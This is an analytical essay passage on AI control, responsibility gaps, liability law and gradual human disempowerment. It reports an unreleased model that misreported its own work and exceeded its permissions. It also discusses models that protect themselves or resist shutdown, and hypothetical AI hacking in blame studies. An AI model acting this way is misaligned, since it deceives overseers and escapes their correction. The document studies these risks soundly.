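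The review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, people at Anthropic had not lost control of its models in July, partly because the models were still weak. They should not expect the same methods to work on much more capable models. Anthropic's own argument has a similar weak point. The company claims that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did have such misalignment, the company thinks its defences would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

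METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, is similarly mixed on AI that helps to build AI. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is of little use if people cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. This is evidence of poor information, which makes a future loss of control harder to prevent, but it is not evidence that control has already been lost.

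In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, which shows that a company can control whether a model is released without fully controlling how it behaves. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors but worse in two respects than the one before it. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*.

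OpenAI had full control over whether to release the model, and it exercised that control. But it could not reliably control how the model behaved. Because the model was new, this was a failure to gain control rather than a loss of it. The model's dishonesty matters most, because supervisors often depend on an agent's own account of its work. The case also shows that control over one model does not automatically carry over to its successor, and OpenAI expects its future models to be even more capable.

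Suppose a company announced that an unreleased model had been hard to contain in internal tests. The model might have kept exceeding its permissions, or staff might have struggled to stop it. Only the second would be close to a lasting loss of control, because in the first case the company could still decide whether to release the model, use it internally or leave it switched off.

Using the model only internally would not necessarily make it safe. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own research gives that model access to the work of building the next one, and the people who would have to switch the current model off may have come to rely on it.

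## Who is responsible for what a learning system does

Investigators of the 2026 security incidents could point to human failures, such as the configuration error that connected a test to the real internet. Blame is harder to assign when a system causes harm because of something it learned after its release.

### Matthias's argument

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody is to blame in some of these cases. He begins with ordinary machines, where the maker passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do in normal use. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, and her commands take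 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, she is not to blame, and society bears the loss.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of it and an estimate of how hard it was to cross. Later it avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. This vehicle also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was suitable, that the code was correct, and that the vehicle acted on experience from Mars that was never part of the program.

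Another of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts that learn from the traffic in an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting is expensive. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts have changed their own settings since it installed them. Matthias thinks such errors are unavoidable. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the lifts have to adapt to it and then adapt back by trial and error, so a bad wait is part of how they learn and not a sign of faulty work. He also thinks statistics about overall performance do not help to decide who is responsible for a particular error, since even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, that error could still happen.

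His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over a machine that changes its own rules in use.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Matthias says little about blaming the machine because he is interested in the human side of the problem. He thinks modern societies cannot do without learning machines and does not want people to give them up, so he concludes that morality and law will have to change.

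In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reached the opposite practical conclusion about weapons. He imagined a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. He considered blaming its designers or programmers, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine itself, and found none of these options satisfactory. He then added a premise from the ethics of war, that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon if nobody can be responsible for what it does.

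That added premise is very demanding. An ordinary missile may kill civilians because a part fails through no one's fault, but few people would conclude that every use of missiles is unjust. Sparrow's case is more troubling because the aircraft selects its victims, but it is not obvious why this matters if the aircraft understands no more about killing than the missile does.

### Blame for earlier decisions

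Makers and operators may not control everything a learning machine does, but people can be to blame for events they could not control at the time, as a drunk driver is for his crash. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that any blame for harm by autonomous machines is also indirect and falls on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. The person to blame need not be the one who did the harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of someone who sabotages another person's car and may well be responsible for the accident that follows.

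The drunk driver is responsible even though he does not know whom he will hit or where, because he knows that drunk driving tends to hurt people. Similarly, the lift company could not have known that its lifts would strand this executive on this day, but it could have known that lifts that learn by trial and error would sometimes keep someone waiting far too long. It could have made them answer every call within five minutes, whatever they had learned. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the company might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise the dangers, but he calls this a different point. It seems to be the main point, because the decision to sell the lifts without a limit on waiting times made the half-hour wait possible.

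Sometimes the earlier decision was reasonable. If the company tested the lifts and set a limit, and a freak combination of events still defeated it, nobody is to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call this an accident rather than a responsibility gap, like the loss of the technician's vehicle in the sandstorm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a similar argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. People accept that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller think people can accept the same for AI if developers make the risk as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but its meaning for AI is still disputed.

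Indirect blame weakens as a system's behavior becomes harder for its makers to foresee. A developer who lets a customer service agent rewrite its own instructions can foresee that it will sometimes pay the wrong refunds. She may be unable to foresee that its notes about refunds will lead it to reveal customers' addresses. In that case, she can be blamed only for releasing a system that could change in unknown ways. This may be a serious fault if the agent had access to sensitive records, because not knowing how a system might change is a reason for caution. It may not be a fault if the agent had little access and she had tested it thoroughly.

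Ignorance also stops being an excuse once a risk has been documented. Before 2025, a developer could honestly have said she did not know that an agent might refuse far fewer harmful requests after saving notes on fixing bugs. Since Shao and colleagues published their experiment, a developer of coding agents should know that this can happen, even if she cannot predict when.

Some writers fear that companies will use autonomous systems to escape blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that this loophole disappears because anyone who sets up a system for this purpose is to blame for doing so. Their answer covers deliberate evasion, but a company is more likely to never check what its system has learned. It is then at fault for not checking, which is harder to prove.

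People can also be responsible for agents they direct, even without controlling every action. Johannes Himmelreich has argued that a commander can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, much as she can be for what her soldiers do. Sven Nyholm has argued that a self-driving car acts under the supervision of people who choose where it goes, can stop it, or can update it, and that we should look for responsibility among them. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, points out that other uses of AI may have nobody in a role like the commander's, as when a self-driving car makes an error that its developers could not reasonably have predicted.

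Even in an army, the comparison with soldiers depends on what the commander knows. She can question her soldiers, and they share much of her understanding of what is right. If a weapon has kept learning since she trained with it, it may no longer respond to her orders as she expects. She could refuse to use it until someone has retested it, and she is to blame if she doesn't bother. But if the weapon keeps learning during a battle, there is no time to retest it.

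Indirect blame is hardest to assign when many people contributed to a harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car whose behaviour depends on its driver, its manufacturer, separate companies that supplied the software and the machine learning, other drivers whose journeys provided data, and several public agencies. If the car has an avoidable crash, each person involved may truthfully say that she could not have predicted or prevented it alone. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and large bureaucracies had it long before AI. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap from new AI systems can be reduced to the problem of many hands and to questions about collective agency.

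If that is right, one remedy is to blame the organisation, since a company can be a moral agent even when no single employee did much wrong. This works best when one organisation made all the important decisions. When a system learns in use, however, it learns from thousands of customers who belong to no organisation and may not know they are teaching it. Matthias also noticed this, writing that the programmer of such a machine hands over part of her control to its surroundings. Still, the decision to let the system learn from customers usually belongs to a company.

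### Whether there is any blame to place

A harm for which no human is to blame leaves a responsibility gap only if blame is still fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that this idea is incoherent. In their view, if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so whenever blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone and there is no gap.

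The argument is valid, but it proves less than it seems to, because it depends on what "fitting" means. A defender of the gap could drop the word and say that when a learning car kills a child, the parents reasonably want someone to bear the blame, but nobody deserves to. This can happen whatever people call it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that such situations may increase the desire for a scapegoat, so they can harm innocent people as well as frustrate victims.

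Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more convincing about why people expect to find blame. Sparrow remarks that a human who did what his robot did would immediately be charged with war crimes. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap partly by whether a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the anthropomorphic mistake. They say that if the machine has no moral understanding, a young child is a better comparison, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler hurts a playmate. The comparison is good, but adults can still be responsible for what a toddler does, for example if they left a kitchen knife within reach and the toddler used it.

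Few people defend blaming the machine itself. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compares it to the Persian king Xerxes ordering his men to whip the sea as punishment for bad weather. On this view, current systems have no intentions, do not respond to moral reasons and cannot feel bad about what they have done. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the other side. Punishing a system that learns has some appeal, because a penalty could change what it does next. But a developer could make the same change by retraining the system, and nobody would think that retraining it gave the victim justice.

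### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame and ask what people should do then. Goetze describes a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't pour it, but if they only told the child off and went on eating, the other guests would think they had failed to understand something about being parents. They ought to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up.

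Goetze argues that developers have vicarious responsibility for what their systems do, much as parents do for what their child does, and traces it to "moral entanglement". Parents shape a child so much that nobody can say exactly where their agency ends and the child's begins. Developers are entangled with their systems in a similar way because, even when a system learns from data, they choose the data and the reward and judge when the training has succeeded. When the system does harm, they should apologise, help the victims, explain what happened and correct the system, even though they may not be to blame.

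A system that keeps learning after release has a looser connection with its developers, because nobody judges whether the later training has succeeded. After it has learned from customers for years, the developers' choices may explain its behaviour no better than a man's upbringing explains his at 50. Goetze thinks that the parents of an adult who commits a violent crime still owe some response, unless they are estranged, so by analogy the developers' duty would weaken but not disappear. A company that still runs the system and earns money from it has a more recent connection than the engineers who built it, and probably a stronger duty.

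Maximilian Kiener (2025) argues that people can make themselves responsible by choosing to, much as they can take on an obligation by making a promise. Champagne and Tonkens had earlier proposed that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever the robots under her command do. Kiener objects that blame requires fault, so her offer does not make her blameworthy if she did nothing wrong, and it adds nothing if she was at fault.

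In Kiener's view, a person can take on answerability, a duty to explain the harm to those who suffered it. This may bring further duties, such as apologising and trying to prevent the harm from happening again. She can accept answerability before or after the harm, but she must have had some part in developing or using the system, because an apology from a stranger would mean little and might be insulting. Since it is possible that nobody will volunteer, Kiener suggests that certain jobs could require people to accept answerability.

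Answerability is better suited than blame to systems that change, because it doesn't depend on foresight. But the main duty of an answerable person is to explain. Suppose an engineer agrees in March to answer for an agent that rewrites itself, and in June it harms a customer. She can apologise and arrange a refund, but she can't explain why the agent acted as it did unless someone has kept a record of its changes. If her employer makes answerability part of her job without keeping such a record, she may be unable to do what she agreed to.

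### Four gaps, and a proposal to replace the concept

Blame is only one of the things that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

- A culpability gap arises when nobody is open to legitimate blame for a wrong, as in the avoidable car crash.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
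- A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies. Some US states used private contractors' systems to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not say why the systems had failed.
- An active responsibility gap arises when people who design or use AI are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A manager may sincerely believe that her product's effect on users' privacy is not her concern. A soldier may know the law of war but not have enough training to use a new weapon lawfully.

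Each of these gaps can arise even when a system doesn't learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace much of the problem in public administration to outsourcing, trade secrecy and the shift of much decision-making power from officials who met citizens in person to programmers and data analysts whom citizens never see.

When a system changes itself, this mostly makes its decisions harder to explain. A doctor might learn how her diagnostic system weighs symptoms, but her explanation will go out of date if the system keeps learning. If a citizen appeals in September against a decision made in June, the office may accurately describe how the system works in September, but it can't explain the decision unless it has kept the June version.

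Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against expecting one tool to close all four gaps. Software that explains an AI system's decisions does not help if the engineer who receives the explanation thinks safety is someone else's job. New compensation rules may leave public officials just as unable to justify their decisions. The gaps can reinforce one another, since people who expect to avoid blame have less reason to learn how to prevent harm.

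In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones. The first, an epistemic responsibility gap, is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. The second, a control misalignment, is a problem with how control over a system is distributed.

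Suppose an agent that rewrites itself deletes a hospital's appointments, and its supplier has kept only the current version. Someone may be to blame, perhaps an employee who approved a careless edit, but nobody can find out who. This is an epistemic gap, which better records would help to close. Now suppose the records are complete and show that the hospital noticed the problem at once but could not stop the agent, while the supplier could have stopped it but was not watching. Control was in the wrong place, and the hospital needs a switch to turn the agent off.

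Veluwenkamp's proposal has the advantage that each problem it identifies suggests a remedy, whereas the gap Matthias described seems to have none. The proposal helps less when the records are complete and the right people had control, but someone was hurt anyway. Goetze and Kiener say more about what people owe the victim in such cases.

### How people divide responsibility in experiments

Philosophers disagree about who deserves blame, but ordinary people seem willing to assign it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five studies of how people divide responsibility between humans and AI. British and American participants, recruited online, read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the loss and how much it was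 to blame. They also rated how well each party could have foreseen the loss, and how likely the loss would have been without that party.

In the first study, 50 people read that a user had asked the AI to make money and that the AI had decided to do it by hacking. They gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the loss and 78 for blame, compared with 42 and 45 for the user.

The second study, with about 160 people, varied who made the decisions. In one version, the user told the AI to hack the accounts. Another repeated the original story. In a third, the AI decided by itself to seek power and chose hacking as a way to get money. The table gives the average ratings.

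| Who decided | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the user more when the AI was following orders, even though the AI carried out the theft. When the AI had chosen the hacking, also choosing the goal made no significant difference to its causal rating, and the user's rating hardly fell. Participants still gave the user a blame rating of almost 50 when the AI had set its own goal, which suggests that they hold users partly responsible even for systems those users did not direct.

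In their third study, Carro and Lagnado recruited another 160 people and swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack, participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25. In the second study, they had rated the blame of an AI that made the same decision at 74. When the AI ordered the hacking and the person carried it out, participants still blamed the person more, at about 87 compared with 57 for the AI.

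The fourth study, with a final sample of 159, added the developer. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it to beat competitors, and the user ordered the hacking. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. The developer's causal rating did not differ significantly from the user's in the first version or from the AI's in the second. Adding the developer lowered people's ratings of the user, especially when she had asked only for money, but had little effect on their ratings of the AI.

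In the fifth study, 160 people read about an AI made of two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model and more to blame. Describing the AI as two parts also cut the user's blame from 50 to 28, although her actions were the same.

These results suggest that people will find someone or something to blame when an AI system acts on its own. They don't refute Matthias, who asked who deserves blame, and participants who blame an AI may be making the mistake that Goetze compares to whipping the sea. The fifth study is the most worrying for courts, because judgments of legal causation often rest on common sense. If the way software is described can nearly halve a user's blame, lawyers will have an incentive to choose descriptions that favor their clients.

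Carro and Lagnado studied one kind of crime and measured what people say, not what they would do on a jury. They varied who chose the goal and the means, but not how much the AI had changed since its release. It remains unknown whether people would blame a developer less for something her system learned years later.

### What European law requires

Under strict liability, a court can order a person or company to pay compensation for certain harms without deciding whether it was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies this principle to products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

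A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release affects the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive therefore holds manufacturers responsible for the kind of unpredictability that Matthias's lift company offered as an excuse.

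Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the cause of the defect was within the "manufacturer's control" and was either software or a lack of necessary safety updates. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it makes, authorises or consents to a change, or if it is able to supply updates. A company that can update its robot therefore has control of it in the legal sense, even if it has no idea what the robot has learned. Matthias thought responsibility requires far more control than this.

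The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to have them assessed against its requirements before release and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes from continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider might state that its system will adjust the importance of certain qualifications within fixed limits. If the system instead began to judge applicants by their home addresses, this exception would not apply.

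The rule suits developers who can set limits that will hold no matter what the system learns, such as a fixed cap on refunds. It helps little with an agent that can rewrite most of its own code, because nobody could list the possible changes in advance.

Matthias's argument doesn't apply to strict liability, which can hold a person responsible for a harm they had no control over, in his sense. He treated moral and legal responsibility together, but under strict liability a person can be legally responsible without being morally responsible. In another of his examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. If a court finds the dog defective, the manufacturer has to compensate the child, however careful its engineers were. The executive on the 34th floor would get nothing under the directive, which covers injury, damage to property and loss of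 data but not purely financial losses.

Foresight still matters in the law. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is what science made it possible to know, so a manufacturer is not excused because it failed to look for the defect.

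Paying compensation is also different from accepting blame. The robot dog's manufacturer may have done nothing wrong, and its insurer may pay the compensation. For this reason, Goetze regards legal liability as a workaround that leaves the moral problem unsolved. The child's parents may still want an apology, and may want to know why the dog learned to gallop and whether others like it are learning the same thing. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, but if nobody recorded what the dog learned, the parents will receive the money without an explanation.

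## What happens to human agency

People might lose agency by deciding very little for themselves, even if courts made the right company pay for every harm that an AI system caused. In *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (2007) held that agents intentionally influence how they function and the circumstances they live in. On his account, people do this by forming intentions, thinking ahead, holding themselves to their own standards, and examining whether their judgement is sound.

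### Acting alone, through others and together

Bandura distinguished three forms of human agency:

- Personal agency: someone acts on what she can control herself.
- Proxy agency: she gets others, who have the knowledge or means that she lacks, to act on her behalf.
- Collective agency: people pool their knowledge, skills and resources and act together.

A tenant whose roof leaks can patch it herself, ask a lawyer to press the landlord, or withhold rent together with her neighbours.

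Using an AI system is usually proxy agency, but not everything that acts in a person's name extends her agency. The tenant acts through her lawyer because she chose him, knows roughly what a lawyer's letter can achieve, and can dismiss him. If a court assigned him to her, told her nothing about his plans and refused to let her replace him, he might still win the case, but she would have little part in it. Proxy agency therefore seems to require that a person choose her proxy, have some understanding of what it will do, and be able to withdraw.

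People can use a tool well with only a shallow understanding of it. Bandura describes a driver who knows nothing about combustion or transmission but gets where she wants to go because she knows what the wheel and pedals do. Similarly, people can use a language model well without knowing anything about its weights. But the driver relies on the pedals working the same way every day. If the car's software swapped them overnight, her ignorance of the engine would matter. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may likewise respond to a familiar request in a new way. Its user can still choose another agent or stop using this one, but she no longer knows when she should.

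Fast-changing AI affects proxy agency most directly. It can also weaken personal agency if people lose skills or come to rely on bad advice. The largest claims are about collective agency.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI system seizing it. This would be a passive loss of control across whole societies.

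The argument starts from the reasons why institutions serve people at all. People vote and choose what to buy, which gives them some explicit control. Institutions also need people in order to function. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so an institution that treats people badly enough will eventually fail. If AI can do the work instead, institutions lose this second reason to serve people, and votes and purchases may lose some of their force too. Kulveit and colleagues trace the process through three domains:

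1. In the economy, AI systems become better or cheaper than people at more and more jobs, including management. Companies that keep people in those jobs lose business to companies that don't. People earn less, so their spending has less effect on what companies produce, and they also take part in fewer economic decisions.
2. In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of the news, stories, arguments and companionship that people consume. Until now, a society whose ideas left its members unable to work or raise children could not last long. If AI does the work and spreads the ideas, harmful ideas can survive for longer.
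3. In the state, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its administration from AI systems has less reason to listen to citizens. Politicians still pass laws, but they rely on AI to draft them and even to explain what existing law says. Citizens may keep the vote and yet be unable to follow what they are voting on.

In *Position*, a machine-learning conference version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes may reinforce one another. Economic power shapes culture and political decisions, while cultural change alters how people spend and vote. They think humans could irreversibly lose influence as a result.

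The argument requires only capable AI systems and enough competition that people who refuse to use them lose out. None of these steps requires an AI system to be an agent or to disobey anyone. By October 2026 the argument had reached general news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which quotes one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

### Objections and replies

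An online critique, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the machines, and AI can invest the income for them. If AI systems did earn money, governments could take more than half of it in tax. If machines did all the work in a country and 1% of its people owned them, the other 99% would lose most of their economic influence, but the owners would have more than ever. The post estimates that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

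One reply is that ownership is worth only as much as the state's enforcement of it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on investments and has no useful skill cannot. Ownership can also become a formality. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. This shows that a title can outlast the power it once carried. It is weaker evidence that the powerful would fail to notice the loss, since English kings fought hard for their powers and Charles I was executed.

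On culture, the post argues that people with money will decide which products succeed, and that those harmed by AI content will visibly do badly, so others won't copy them. But people's tastes come partly from the culture around them. A reader chooses her news based on interests that earlier news helped to form. This makes consumer choice a weaker safeguard than the post assumes, though it does not show that culture will become harmful to people.

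The post is more persuasive about leaders. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose power, and the group is small enough to reach an agreement. Defenders of the argument answer that a leader may accept a bargain that makes her powerful for life and leaves nothing to anyone after her. They also expect an institution's AI to serve the institution. A tax office's system might follow the office's rules perfectly and become so central to its work that no minister could change its course. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whom an "aligned" system obeys, and an obedient system can still work against most of the people it affects.

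The post also suggests that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, perhaps with AI's help. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related criticism that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that worsens the decline, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds, so the trend may branch or reverse.

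History supports him, since new technologies have often met organised resistance. But resistance takes collective agency, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. Dockers who strike while they still load the ships can bargain over how the port brings in machines, but once machines have replaced them all, no dockers are left to strike. Slow change helps people only if they act while others still depend on them.

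Another critic, Matthew Barnett, questions whether peaceful disempowerment would be bad at all. Commenting on Kulveit's post announcing the paper, he pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and that people generally don't regret this. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy grew. This supports the idea that a group can lose relative power and still live well. However, the aristocrats became ordinary citizens who could vote and earn a living, while people in a fully automated economy might have neither political nor economic influence. Even if they lived well, they could still lack agency, as patients in a comfortable hospital ward often do.

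### Human controllers as an AI's proxies

*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) starts from a theory developed by the researchers Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. They argued that an AI with almost any fixed final goal would try to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged, improve itself, become more efficient and acquire resources, because each of these would help it achieve the goal. Estep thinks that current language models have no such final goal and only take on their users' goals temporarily.

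Yet companies do nearly all of these things for the models. They guard them against theft and tampering, stop rivals from copying them, improve them, make them more efficient, and buy chips and electricity for them. Estep therefore calls the companies the AI's proxies, which reverses Bandura's relation, though he accepts that the companies do all this for their own purposes.

Estep also argues that the arrangement is temporary. The dispositions and the agency pass gradually to AI as companies hand it more of this work, as Anthropic already has with most of its code. He compares this to a car with a full set of controls and a self-driving system that learns from everything its human driver does. The system gradually takes over until the driver's controls no longer do anything.

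The first half of the thesis is accurate but does little to show that humans are losing agency. A dairy farmer protects her cows, improves the herd and buys land for it without agency passing to the cows. The argument depends on the second half, which conflates two changes. An AI system may take over the task of guarding its own servers, or it may become disposed to protect itself regardless of what its owners want. A company could delegate the task and still switch the system off. Estep thinks that models which seem to protect themselves are imitating human behaviour in their training data. He could answer that imitation is enough to threaten human control, since a system that resists shutdown because people would do so is no easier to shut down. He also asks whether owners would want to stop a system that runs critical infrastructure. If they wouldn't, the system could keep running without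 resisting.

Estep's remedies fit poorly with his diagnosis. He wants people to merge with AI, and suggests that the major AI systems join in one coordinated global architecture that preserves human input. But users who wanted to leave that system would have no other to switch to.

### When delegation extends agency

Handing over decisions often gives people more agency. A passenger flying to Lisbon decides nothing about the flight, but she reaches a city she could not have reached on foot that day. Chai and Railton make the same point about driverless taxis, which would be useless if riders had to specify every turn. The rider sets a destination and the car works out how to get there, with less human oversight. A small manufacturer that hires an accountant can spend its time making things. Millions of people use a modern banking system and a city's food supply to live as they choose, although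 nobody understands the whole of either.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* goes further and says that keeping well-aligned AI from making decisions could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Better decisions by AI could give people more control over what happens to them, much as collision-avoidance software does for pilots.

Relying on a proxy works in these examples because of the arrangements around the proxy. Regulators and mechanics can inspect the engines that the passenger can't. She can fly with another airline, and her pilot wants to land safely too. She needs to understand little herself because other people understand the plane and act on what they know, so her proxy agency depends on a good deal of collective agency.

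The same arrangements could support delegation to AI, but people must update them as the system changes. People also need to be able to stop delegating. A bank that uses AI to make lending decisions loses that ability when its last employees who can assess a borrower retire. The case for delegation is therefore strong for stable, well-tested systems with competitors, and weaker for a system that changes faster than anyone checks it.

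### Which humans have control

Suppose a company updates the model behind a widely used AI assistant. The directors approved the update and can withdraw it. A shop that built its customer service on the assistant can switch suppliers, at some expense. A warehouse worker whose shifts the assistant schedules can complain or resign. A woman whose benefit claim it assesses did not choose it, doesn't know how it works and can't take her claim elsewhere. The update doesn't shift control among these people, because the directors keep theirs and the claimant had none beforehand.

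The phrase "humans have lost control" hides these differences. Jedlička describes a "tech-industrial complex" in which a handful of corporations, supported by finance and government, control leading AI research. Estep also says that a few powerful people and organisations are setting the terms on which humans and AI will live together, often without much deliberation. If so, most people have little direct control over AI to lose.

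The remedies also differ. Better methods of containing and correcting models would help the directors keep control of their product, but they would do nothing for the benefit claimant. She needs an explanation, an appeal to someone who can overrule the system, and a vote that affects which systems the office may use. Better containment and correction might even make her position worse, since an AI that reliably obeys its owner gives that owner more power over everyone else. Preventing runaway machines is worthwhile, but it does not ensure that control is distributed fairly, which also matters.

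### How talk of machine agency hides decisions

The sentence "AI is replacing illustrators" leaves out the publishers who chose to buy images from a software company and stop hiring illustrators. Jedlička criticises theories that treat technology as the main source of agency in history. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People exercise agency both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it.

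Human agency can be easy to overlook when an AI system changes itself. If a system rewrites its instructions and then cancels patients' appointments, people may naturally say that the system did it, even though an engineer gave it permission to edit its instructions and a hospital manager connected it to the appointments system. Timaite and Castelle worry that companies may shift blame onto their products. That worry applies even if the system really is an agent, because the people involved still have agency too.

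A publisher may be free in theory to refuse AI images, but in practice it could go bankrupt if its rivals use them. When people say that nobody can stop a technology, they often mean that nobody can stop it alone. Publishers acting together, or a legislature, would have more choice.

Believing that humans have lost control of AI can also help make it true. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, as when customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing withdraw their money and ruin it. Bandura held that people have little incentive to act unless they believe their actions can have an effect. A legislator who is convinced that nobody can control how AI evolves has little reason to draft a law about it. But beliefs about AI can also provoke people to act. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI may provoke serious social conflict before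 any such AI exists, a break he calls a "social singularity".

### Skills after working with AI

People can take back a task only if they can still do it. The best-known evidence on whether people keep that ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines.

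In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined records of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The study compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjusting for other factors. But neither doctors nor patients were randomly assigned, so a change in the kinds of patients, the season or an existing trend could explain some or all of the fall.

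A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
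|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had access to it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant gain or loss of skill in either group from the first phase to the last. Individual results varied widely. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36% to 29%, while another's rose from 14% to 28%.

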